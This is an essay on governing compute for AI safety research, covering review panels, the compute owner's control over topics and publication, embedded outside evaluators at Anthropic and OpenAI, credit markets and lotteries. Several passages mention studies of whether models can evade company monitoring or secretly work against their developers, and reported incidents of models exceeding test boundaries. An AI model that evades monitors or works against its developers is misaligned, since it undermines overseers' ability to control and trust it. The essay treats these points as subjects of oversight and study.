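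Conflict-of-interest rules usually don't cover reviewers who share an applicant's theories. Someone who has worked on interpretability for years may be too kind to proposals in that field and too harsh on a study of its limits. A company could ask reviewers in advance which approaches they find promising, then check whether their scores follow those preferences. It could also give every proposal at least one sympathetic and one sceptical reviewer, though it would then have to accept more disagreement among reviewers.

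Some of that disagreement is about which risks matter. A reviewer who worries most about terrorists using AI to make weapons will rank proposals differently from one who worries about models that deceive their developers. If the panel averages their scores, the choice between the two risks depends on which reviewers were available. It would be better for the resource holder to decide how much compute each risk should get and have reviewers compare projects within each area. The resource holder may choose badly, but it would be clear who had made the choice.

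Averaging scores also puts risky projects at a disadvantage. A proposal with scores of 10, 10, 3 and 3 averages 6.5 and ranks below one that every reviewer gives a 7. ESO partly remedied this by putting low-ranked proposals back on the list for discussion when reviewers disagreed strongly about them. A company could also let each reviewer save one project per round regardless of its average. That might rescue some brilliant ideas, but it would make favours between friends much more valuable.

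A safety panel also gets little feedback on its choices. The NeurIPS chairs had to wait seven years for their citation counts, and a safety result may be valuable because it prevents something from happening. Reviewers could instead predict specific results, such as whether the altered text will still reduce bad choices in a model with 69 billion parameters. The company would then learn which reviewers understand the experiments, but not which of them can tell whether an experiment matters.

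### Checking the panel

A company can correct for harsh and lenient reviewers by shifting and rescaling each reviewer's scores so that every reviewer has the same average and spread, as ESO does. This works when everyone reviews dozens of proposals. A reviewer with only eight may give low marks because those eight happen to be bad, and the correction would then raise them unfairly.

More reviewers would reduce noise, but with quickly diminishing returns. In Patat's model, going from five reviewers to ten raises two panels' agreement on the top quarter of proposals from 53 to 62 percent. Each extra reviewer loses research time, and in a small field may be less qualified or have a conflict of interest.

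A company could also repeat the NeurIPS experiment on its own panel. NeurIPS had a tenth of its papers judged twice, which increased its reviewers' workload by about 10 percent. A company with 40 safety proposals per quarter would learn almost nothing from judging only four of them twice. It would have to duplicate all 40, and even then, if the panels disagreed on 10, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent. Several quarters of results would give a better estimate, but each quarter would require twice the usual reviewing work.

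### AI models as reviewers

AI already helps to choose reviewers. ALMA has used machine learning to match proposals with reviewers since 2023. In ESO's trial, a program compared the text of each proposal with the reviewers' published papers. When it predicted that a reviewer knew little about a proposal's subject, the reviewer agreed in about 80 percent of cases. It had no basis for a prediction when a reviewer had published very little, which would be a problem with many young safety researchers.

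There is less reason to trust AI models with the judgments themselves. In *AgentReview* (2024), language models played all the roles in a simulated conference. As the number of hostile reviewers rose from none to three, the average rating dropped from 5.11 to 3.35. CABAL also uses simulated reviewers, to study how collusion affects who reviews which paper and what they write. Simulations like these can reveal weaknesses in a set of rules, but not how often real reviewers are hostile or whether a model can recognise a good research proposal.

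An AI reviewer could easily look more reliable than it is. If it gives the same proposal the same score every time, it will pass any test for noise, even if its judgment is poor. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two human committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Ten copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't be counted as ten independent reviewers. Applicants could learn what the model scores highly and write their proposals to suit it.

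A company could try an AI reviewer without much risk by having it score proposals after the human panel has decided. If two human panels had judged the same proposals, the company could see whether the model agrees with each panel about as often as the panels agree with each other. A similar rate of agreement would only show that the model can imitate a panel. The company would probably have to use its own model, because proposals may contain secrets, and that model might then be judging research into its own flaws. For now, it seems safer to use AI models to look for missing information and arithmetic errors, which a person can check in a few minutes.

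## What the owners of the compute control

The owner of the compute can decide which research runs on it without changing any reviewer's score. Suppose a company has set aside 2 million GPU-hours, and a panel ranks six safety proposals that need 500,000 each. The top four would go ahead. The third-ranked proposal would test whether an AI model can get past the company's own monitoring. If executives don't want that study, they can halve the set-aside, so that only the top two get compute. They can also leave monitoring off the list of eligible topics, give the team chips that are too slow for the study, or let the study run and then object to its publication.

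Each of these steps can also have an innocent explanation, such as a smaller budget or a shortage of fast chips. An outsider who sees only the ranking and the final awards can't tell whether the reason was innocent.

### From the size of the pool to permission to publish

The owners of the compute control how much of it is available to researchers, which usually matters most. OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests without finding any fault with its research. The owners' next most important control is over the choice of topics. UKRI left AI safety off the priority areas for its open access call, so a reviewer who followed the instructions would have had reason to mark a safety proposal down.

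Whoever picks the reviewers can influence the scores in advance. Suppose four of the ten people qualified to judge the monitoring study dislike its approach. If the company draws three reviewers at random, at least two will be sceptics one time in three. A manager who picks the three by hand can guarantee a sceptical majority or prevent one. Sometimes managers do the reviewing themselves, as Mark Chen does when he ranks OpenAI's research projects.

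Hardware and queue priority affect a project after it has won its award. Under the CAIS cluster's queue rules, a team that needs one long, large run may get less done than a team with many small ones, however good its proposal was. Staff can make exceptions for longer jobs, which gives them a say over individual approved projects.

A short deadline can limit a study as much as a shortage of chips. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

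Renewal gives the owner of the compute further control after a project starts, as when DiRAC sets the compute for the later years of a three-year project.

The holder may also control what researchers can publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of its post on its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each company approved which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI also used to have clauses requiring departing employees to stay silent. Altman said that it removed them in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

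### Open discretion at NERSC

At NERSC, officials use several of these powers openly. Programme managers at the US Department of Energy award 80 percent of the computer time, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. Another 10 percent goes through ALCC, and NERSC controls the last 10 percent, the Director's Reserve.

The managers work for the offices that fund the department's research, and they give priority to projects those offices already support. Other researchers may apply but must show that their work is of interest to one of the programmes. An excellent proposal can therefore fail because it doesn't fit the department's mission, and applicants can know this beforehand.

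The Director's Reserve is less open. It mostly supports strategic initiatives and collaborations, and applicants must arrange this with NERSC before submitting a proposal. NERSC also uses it for exploratory awards of up to 250 CPU node-hours, which newcomers can request at any time. Before granting one, NERSC staff ask the department's managers how likely the project is to win a full award later, so the managers' priorities affect even the smallest awards.

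An AI company could similarly publish who decides on each share of its safety compute and for what purpose. But we can infer little from NERSC's example about how a company would treat research on its own products. A manager at an AI company could lose a product launch if a safety study finds that the model deceives its users, while a programme manager who funds a fusion reactor simulation loses little if it disproves somebody's theory.

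### Outside evaluators at AI companies

The best-documented cases of outsiders using a frontier company's internal systems involve evaluators who examine the company itself. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated terms with them rather than holding an open competition. These cases are evidence of what a company allows when it sets the terms, but not of how well a review panel would work.

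On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Otherwise, Anthropic's employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

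Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than the way METR was appointed, because banks don't choose their examiners.

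On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research labs: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Much the same access as its risk assessment staff |
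| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, compute |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, compute |
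| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Access to internal models and systems |

In a six-week pilot starting in early December, OpenAI pays for Transluce's compute and supplies the computers and desks, but Transluce accepts no money, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Nobody has said how many GPU-hours Transluce will get. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

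OpenAI may request redactions from both Apollo and Transluce. It can ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes these terms in a review of the agreements in his newsletter, thezvi.

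Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the most worrying behaviour it finds is in one of those models, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it cannot tell the public.

Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none of the evaluators will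 check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI but has much broader access at Anthropic. METR's competence can't explain the difference. OpenAI may have wanted to start with a small trial, or may have bargained harder. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

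### Do unwelcome questions go unasked?

The argument for independence from resource holders is that researchers avoid questions whose answers the holder might dislike, because they depend on the holder to renew their access and the holder gains from favourable findings. This can happen without any threats, since researchers can guess what would put their access at risk.

Some safety researchers depend more than others on the companies that control the compute. A safety team inside a company depends on it for salaries as well as compute. Transluce doesn't need OpenAI's money, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Nvidia's pledge or a grant from the AI Safety Fund wouldn't change that. The two organizations plan to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still wants something from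 OpenAI. SecureBio is in a similar position, because Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights after its current review. METR is probably less dependent on either company, since it could continue its work at one if the other dropped it.

The second premise is only partly true. A company benefits from learning about a dangerous flaw before its customers do, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". But the company may want to keep the flaw out of the news. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents, and a critical public report could help the state's case. A company in this position has good reason to allow research that could embarrass it but restrict its publication. So the company's interests probably limit what the public learns more than what the company itself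 learns.

The conclusion is hard to test because nobody keeps a record of proposals that researchers decided not to write. Medicine offers some indirect evidence. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by manufacturers had favourable results 27 percent more often than other studies. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the gap, which may partly come from earlier choices, such as which rival treatment to test against. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on how topics are chosen, found that companies tend to favour questions about products they can sell.

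The parallel is imperfect. Drug companies often design the studies they sponsor and need good results to sell the drug, while Transluce chooses its own methods within the agreed scope and takes no payment. But a medical researcher can usually buy the drug and run a separate trial, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can do that with an unreleased model.

The evidence from the AI companies is mixed. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at a developer, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. But Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, which is one of the least welcome questions an evaluator could ask. Depending on a company evidently doesn't rule out such research. It may have more effect on questions about the company's own conduct, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

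Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now tell evaluators less.

### Why the owner needs the power to stop work

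The owners of the compute have good reason to keep some control. Their engineers know which checkpoints are damaged, which tests give misleading results and which experiments somebody has already tried. An outside panel without this knowledge could use millions of GPU-hours on a question that an engineer could have answered in an afternoon.

The company also bears most of the legal risk when something goes wrong. Safety tests can be dangerous because testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. If an outside team's experiment attacked a hospital's computers, the public would blame the company that owned the model, and a court might too.

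Some work could do harm even if it went as planned. A job that copies a model's weights to an outside computer could put them within reach of thieves, who could then remove every safeguard. A study of how well a model designs weapons might first have to make it better at designing them. Someone has to be able to stop such work within minutes, which a committee that meets once a quarter can't do. The person who stops it may be unable to explain why in public without describing the danger.

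Publication also carries risks. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive. A report that explains exactly how to get around a monitor could help someone do it.

These arguments justify a technical check before an experiment, an emergency stop during it and narrow redactions afterwards, but not letting the company choose the topics or the reviewers, or reject a study because the result might be embarrassing. It isn't always clear which controls are justified. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. For example, Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture with METR, but architecture could affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in text that people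 can check.

### Safeguards against the owner's influence

The most far-reaching safeguard is an independent administrator. A company would hand over a fixed number of GPU-hours, and an outside body would write the call for proposals, choose the reviewers and rank the projects. ALCC works a little like this at NERSC, where it allocates its share of the machine through a separate process, although the Department of Energy runs both. The company could keep the technical check and the emergency stop. To be independent, the administrator would need money from elsewhere, whereas the AI Safety Fund is backed by companies.

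An administrator can't do much if the company halves the pool the following year. Multi-year commitments would help, and multi-year awards would also make researchers less worried about renewal. But a three-year award may last longer than the model it was meant to study, and the company can't move the compute to a better project. The company could instead make shorter awards and decide on renewal before it sees the findings. OpenAI could have done this by guaranteeing Transluce's second assessment before the first began.

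Written reasons for a refusal take very little work to provide. A team told that its experiment was too risky can redesign it. If INCITE's awards committee shortens a project because part of the science was weak, telling the team why lets it strengthen that part. But a company can call almost anything a security risk, so reasons are more useful if someone with access to the secret details can check them.

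Appeals can provide that check if the person who hears them doesn't report to the manager who made the decision. INCITE's appeals cover only errors in the process, so they wouldn't help a team whose topic the holder had excluded. Transluce can escalate a dispute over access, first to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This bypasses the managers but stays within OpenAI. Appeals also need to be quick, because one that takes two weeks uses up a third of a six-week assessment.

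If a company published all requests and awards, outsiders could look for patterns in its decisions. Suppose it approves half of its ordinary safety proposals but only 2 of the 10 that could embarrass it. If each of those 10 also had an even chance, 2 or fewer would be approved about once in 18 tries, so the result could easily be bad luck. If the same thing happened the next year, bringing the total to 4 out of 20, luck would be a poor explanation, because a total that low would occur by chance only about once in 170 tries. The comparison is fair only between proposals of similar quality, so the company would also have to publish the panel's scores. It could delay publishing dangerous details or replace them with a short description.

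If a company wants to do only one of these things, publication is probably the best choice, because it takes little effort and makes misuse of the other powers harder to hide. But it can't reveal questions that researchers never put in a proposal. Before they start negotiating, researchers can help by publishing what they would like to study. METR did so in October, a month before OpenAI announced its agreements, so outsiders could compare the agreements with what METR had wanted to study.

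## Review panels compared with managers, tradable credits and lotteries

A company can let a manager pick the safety projects that get compute, let teams trade compute credits, or draw lots instead of using a review panel. A panel often takes months and uses researchers' time, so it is worth having only if it chooses clearly better projects than these simpler methods would.

### The argument for panels

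The argument for panels has four premises:

1. A written proposal shows how valuable a project is likely to be.
2. Reviewers can use the proposals to rank the projects.
3. The people who hand out the compute follow the ranking.
4. The better choice of projects is worth more than the delay and the labour.

A proposal is a poor guide when even the applicants don't know what a project will produce. The director of one UK computing facility told Zachariadis and colleagues that the size of an allocation is a weak indicator of how much science will come out of it, and that most users don't know enough to predict this. A proposal can also leave out the most important fact, or make a dull project sound exciting.

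Reviewers often disagree, but their average score could still be informative. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of which is discouraging. Among 6,873 grants from the US heart, lung and blood institute, reviewers' rankings hardly predicted which grants would lead to a paper in the top tenth. In a pair of grants where only one led to such a paper, that grant would have had the better ranking 52 percent of the time. But all of these grants had won funding, so the study couldn't show whether reviewers had been right to reject other applications.

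Wang looked at 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine learning conference, and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had room for 10 percent more. Papers with the highest average scores were later cited more than papers drawn at random. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer were cited about as often as the random ones. This counts against the "golden ticket", a rule at some funders that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the others would reject. However, a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more wisely than a score suggests. The papers Wang studied were also finished work, which is easier to judge than a proposal, and Wang could verify later citations for only 70 percent of them.

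A good ranking achieves nothing if an executive strikes out the projects he dislikes, or leaves the panel too little compute to reach them.

Whether the gain is worth the labour depends partly on how the panel works. Wang cites an experiment in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after meeting agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' scores before meeting. A company could probably skip the meeting for most proposals and save much of the labour.

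### Four projects and 100 units

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and four safety projects, each worthless unless it gets all the compute it needs. The values are invented, and nobody could measure a real safety project's value this precisely.

| Project | Units needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: a large training run | 60 | 60 |
| B: a set of evaluations | 30 | 45 |
| C: a replication of a worrying result | 10 | 20 |
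| D: a speculative new method | 40 | 40 (expected) |

The projects need 140 units in total. An accurate panel funds A, B and C, which use exactly 100 units and are worth 125. No other combination that fits is worth more than 105.

Suppose a manager decides alone and refuses C because confirming the worrying result could delay a product. The best remaining choice is A and B, worth 105, which leaves 10 units unused. A manager with the same information but no such motive would fund A, B and C, and could do so the same day.

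The company could instead put the projects in random order and fund each one that still fits. There are 24 possible orders. Ten of them lead to A, B and C, ten to B, C and D, and the four that start with A and D lead to just those two. The average value is

(10 × 125 + 10 × 105 + 4 × 100) / 24 = 112.5

A proportional cut gives every project 71 percent of what it needs, so none can go ahead. The uniform rule does better because its ceiling, 30 units in this case, is enough for B and C. A and D also get 30 units each, which they can't use.

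With tradable credits, each team starts with 25 credits, and each credit buys one unit of compute. Without trading, only C can go ahead. A needs another 35 credits and B another 5. C has 15 to spare, so A and B can both go ahead only if D sells all 25 of its credits. If it does, the company gets A, B and C.

But D has no particular reason to sell. Say the teams can save credits for later and value each at 1. D gains 25 by selling its 25 credits at that price. It also gains 25 (40 − 15) by buying C's spare 15 and completing its own project. If D's team is slightly too optimistic and values its project at 45, it will prefer to buy at any price A is willing to pay. A will then sell 5 credits to B, and the company gets B, C and D.

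| Method | Projects completed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate panel | A, B, C | 125 |
| Manager or panel that refuses C | A, B | 105 |
| Random order | Varies | 112.5 on average |
| Proportional cut | None | 0 |
| Uniform rule | B, C | 65 |
| Equal credits, no trading | C | 20 |
| Equal credits, D buys | B, C, D | 105 |
| Equal credits, D sells | A, B, C | 125 |

Reviewers might reject C as unoriginal because someone has already run the experiment once. The panel would then do no better than the biased manager and worse than the random order. If it made this mistake more than five times in eight, its average result would be worse than the random order's. Ranking C last without rejecting it would do no harm, because no other proposal fits into the 10 units left after A and B.

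Delay can have the same effect. If waiting for the panel reduces each project's value by a tenth, 125 falls to 112.5, and the panel does no better than a lottery held on the first day.

The random order does so well here because all four projects are worth doing and most of them fit. If a fifth project needs 60 units and is worth only 5, the average falls to about 93. A panel that only removed this project would bring the average back to 112.5. So in this example, screening out one bad project adds more value than ranking the good ones perfectly.

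### Managers who decide alone

The closest thing to a test of managers comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. A study that Wang cites found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

This is some evidence that a good manager can take risks that an average score would discourage. But the directors had reviewers' opinions to work with, so it is weak evidence about managers who decide without them. The directors also had less reason to avoid an embarrassing result than managers with a model to ship, such as those at OpenAI.

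### Google's internal market

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Google's engineering teams bought and sold computing capacity. Each team received "budget dollars" and could bid for processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters or offer capacity it already had.

Google set the prices with a simulated clock auction. Prices started higher in crowded clusters than in quiet ones. The software added up what the teams wanted at those prices, raised the price of anything in short supply, and repeated this until demand no longer exceeded supply. All winners paid the same price per unit. Each team received everything in its bid or nothing, so a project like A could not end up with 43 useless units.

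Google ran six auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders. Some large teams sold their capacity in crowded clusters and moved to cheaper ones, while others paid a large premium to stay. A manager would have struggled to decide who should move, because only the teams knew how much work adapting their software would take. In the last three auctions, between 50 and 88 percent of the proposed trades went through, and the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9 to 0.1 percent.

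Teams also learned to profit from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded with a new budgeting process meant to discourage hoarding and overestimating, which the market alone had evidently not stopped.

Google reported these preliminary results about its own system, with no comparison group. They show that teams responded to prices and that the load on the clusters became more even. Stokely and colleagues did not measure whether more valuable work got done or explain how Google set each team's starting budget. For safety research, that budget may matter more than the auction itself.

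### Feeding America's shares

Feeding America, a US charity, runs the best-studied system of tradable credits, which distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 the charity instead ranked the food banks by need and offered each truckload to whichever was at the top of the list. A food bank that refused a load lost its place just as if it had accepted. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2015) recalls a favourite complaint that the charity offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

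Prendergast, an economist, helped design the replacement. Feeding America created a currency called shares and gave more of them to food banks with greater need. It avoided real money because food banks in the poorest areas might be the least able to raise it. Food banks use shares to bid for truckloads, and every night Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid together. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

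The system still held two auctions a day in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) described a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

Food supplied through the system rose from 250 million to about 350 million pounds a year after the change, though Prendergast cautions that there are many possible reasons. In the first seven months, supply rose by 50 million pounds, including 12 million pounds of surplus that food banks put up for sale.

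Three estimates of the benefit are all positive but vary a lot depending on the model. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old rules. He found that the new system was worth as much as 32.7 percent more food, and that 88 percent of food banks were better off. In an earlier version, he put the gain at 17.1 percent. Prendergast estimated, in a later version of his own paper, that each pound of food allocated through the system produced a gain worth almost another pound.

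Altmann attributes 36 percent of the gain to bidding, which lets food banks show how much they want a load, and 48 percent to offering many loads at the same time. A company could get much of the second benefit without credits by offering all of a quarter's compute at once. Teams could then see what is available before they choose, which they can't do when a manager answers each request as it arrives.

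Prendergast notes that a market like this works only if buyers' willingness to pay matches the organisation's goals. That is a reasonable assumption for food banks, which know what is on their shelves and what their clients eat. A safety team also knows things the company doesn't, such as whether it can use older chips or wait until next month. But its bid reflects how much the team wants an experiment, not how much the public would gain from it. The team also can't learn from experience what the retraining experiment is worth to it, as a food bank can by buying cereal many times.

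Credits therefore seem better suited to swapping compute after a panel has set each team's budget. A team whose new model is late could sell this quarter's hours and buy some next quarter. Being able to sell would also give a team that had requested too much a reason to give up its surplus, but it could equally tempt teams to request too much.

### Partial lotteries

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that reviewers should only identify the best proposals and that a lottery should choose among them. They argued that panels can't rank good proposals accurately and that bias influences the rankings instead. A temporary increase in US research money allowed the heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 grants that had missed its cut-off. Wang reports that their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants that had met it, which offers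 some support for Fang and Casadevall's argument.

Several funders now use partial lotteries. The British Academy introduced one in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000, and about 60 percent of applicants pass its quality threshold and enter the draw. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13 percent of applicants before the change and 19 percent after it. Their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. Most of this increase seems to come from their larger share of applications, which is still slightly above their share of awards.

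Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round, and someone has to check each one against the threshold. With a lottery, reviewers don't have to argue over close cases, but checking the extra applications may use up much of the time saved. In the 2025–26 round, 19 percent of applicants won a grant (British Academy). If 60 percent passed the threshold, as before, each applicant who passed had about a one-in-three chance of winning a grant.

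The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds the best proposals directly and draws lots among the next group. NERC (2025) compared four rounds under this system with four earlier ones. Differences in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all smaller under the new system, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and part of it arose because the draws happened to favour groups that usually do worse. The gap between men and women, for example, was about 2 percentage points, but a more typical draw would have left about 4. A lottery also can't correct any bias in the decision about who gets into the draw.

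A foundation in Germany holds its lottery before peer review. Applicants send a description of at most 1,500 characters, and only the 500 who win the draw write a full proposal, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) compared the results with those of the foundation's earlier procedure and estimated that the new method costs 68 percent less than ordinary one-stage review, counting everyone's time. But a draw at this stage would be a bad way to handle project C, because the company could discard a warning about its own model before anyone had read it.

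These studies measured costs, applications and who won, but none shows that a lottery produced better or worse research. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years were too short to find out.

The usual design also has a weakness at its boundaries. A proposal just below the threshold has no chance at all, while one just above it has the same chance as everyone else in the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested two more elaborate designs on real reviews from machine learning conferences. They found that changing one reviewer's score by a single point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose that the chance should rise steadily with the score instead:

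chance = slope × average score + adjustment

A proposal's chance of an award is its average score multiplied by a slope, plus an adjustment that is the same for every proposal. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The funder chooses the slope, then sets the adjustment so that the chances add up to the number of awards. Suppose four proposals with average scores of 2, 4, 7 and 9 out of 10 compete for two awards. With a slope of 0.2, the adjustment is −0.6, and the chances are 0, 20, 80 and 100 percent. If one of four reviewers gives the second proposal another point, its average rises to 4.25, the adjustment falls to −0.625, and the proposal's chance rises to 22.5 percent.

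This formula assumes that all awards are the same size, which is roughly true of many grants. But requests for compute can range from 10,000 to 25 million GPU-hours, so in a single draw, one large winner could take all the available compute. A company should draw lots only between projects of similar size that its reviewers can't rank, and should decide on the largest requests individually.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that lotteries may weaken public trust and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide. Applicants who have experienced one seem less worried. Wang reports that the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the first major government funder to use a lottery, surveyed its applicants and found that they favoured it by about two to one.

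### A mixed design

An AI company could combine these methods. The proposal below uses parts that supercomputer centres, research funders and a few AI companies already use, but nobody has tested them together.

If the company set aside 2 million GPU-hours a quarter for safety research, it could assign 200,000 to a fast route, have a panel allocate 1.5 million, and keep 300,000 in reserve.

The fast route would handle requests of up to 20,000 GPU-hours, about the size of one of Tice's training runs, and urgent work on a new model. One person who isn't responsible for the company's next product would decide within two days. A colleague would check a sample of these decisions afterwards.

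The panel would judge larger requests once a quarter, after engineers had checked the estimates. Reviewers would score the proposals separately and meet only to discuss the largest ones. The company would fund the clear winners and draw lots between proposals of similar size with nearly equal scores. Large projects would get their compute in stages, so the panel wouldn't have to predict everything from a written plan.

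The reserve would cover later stages and emergencies too big for the fast route. With a month left in the quarter, any unclaimed hours could go to the next project on the panel's list.

A named executive could still stop a project or overrule the panel, but would have to give written reasons to the team and to someone who doesn't report to that executive, such as a member of a board committee. The same rule should apply when an executive shrinks the compute pool.

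In the four-project example, the company would keep 10 of its 100 units for small requests. C would get them within days, and the panel would divide the other 90. Its best choice would be to fund A and B, which would bring the total value to 125 even if its reviewers would have rejected C. But the example's numbers happen to suit this design. If another small project had taken the 10 units first, C would have had to wait.

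Teams might split large projects to use the fast route, so each manager's teams would need a quarterly limit. The reserve could also end up going to whoever lobbies hardest, especially if the company never defines what counts as an emergency.

To test whether the panel's review is worth the effort, the company could give compute to a few small, safe projects chosen at random from those the panel rejected. If these turned out as useful as similar projects the panel had approved, the company could replace most of the ranking with a simple quality threshold. The test would need several years of results, and someone would have to judge each project's usefulness without knowing whether the panel had approved it.
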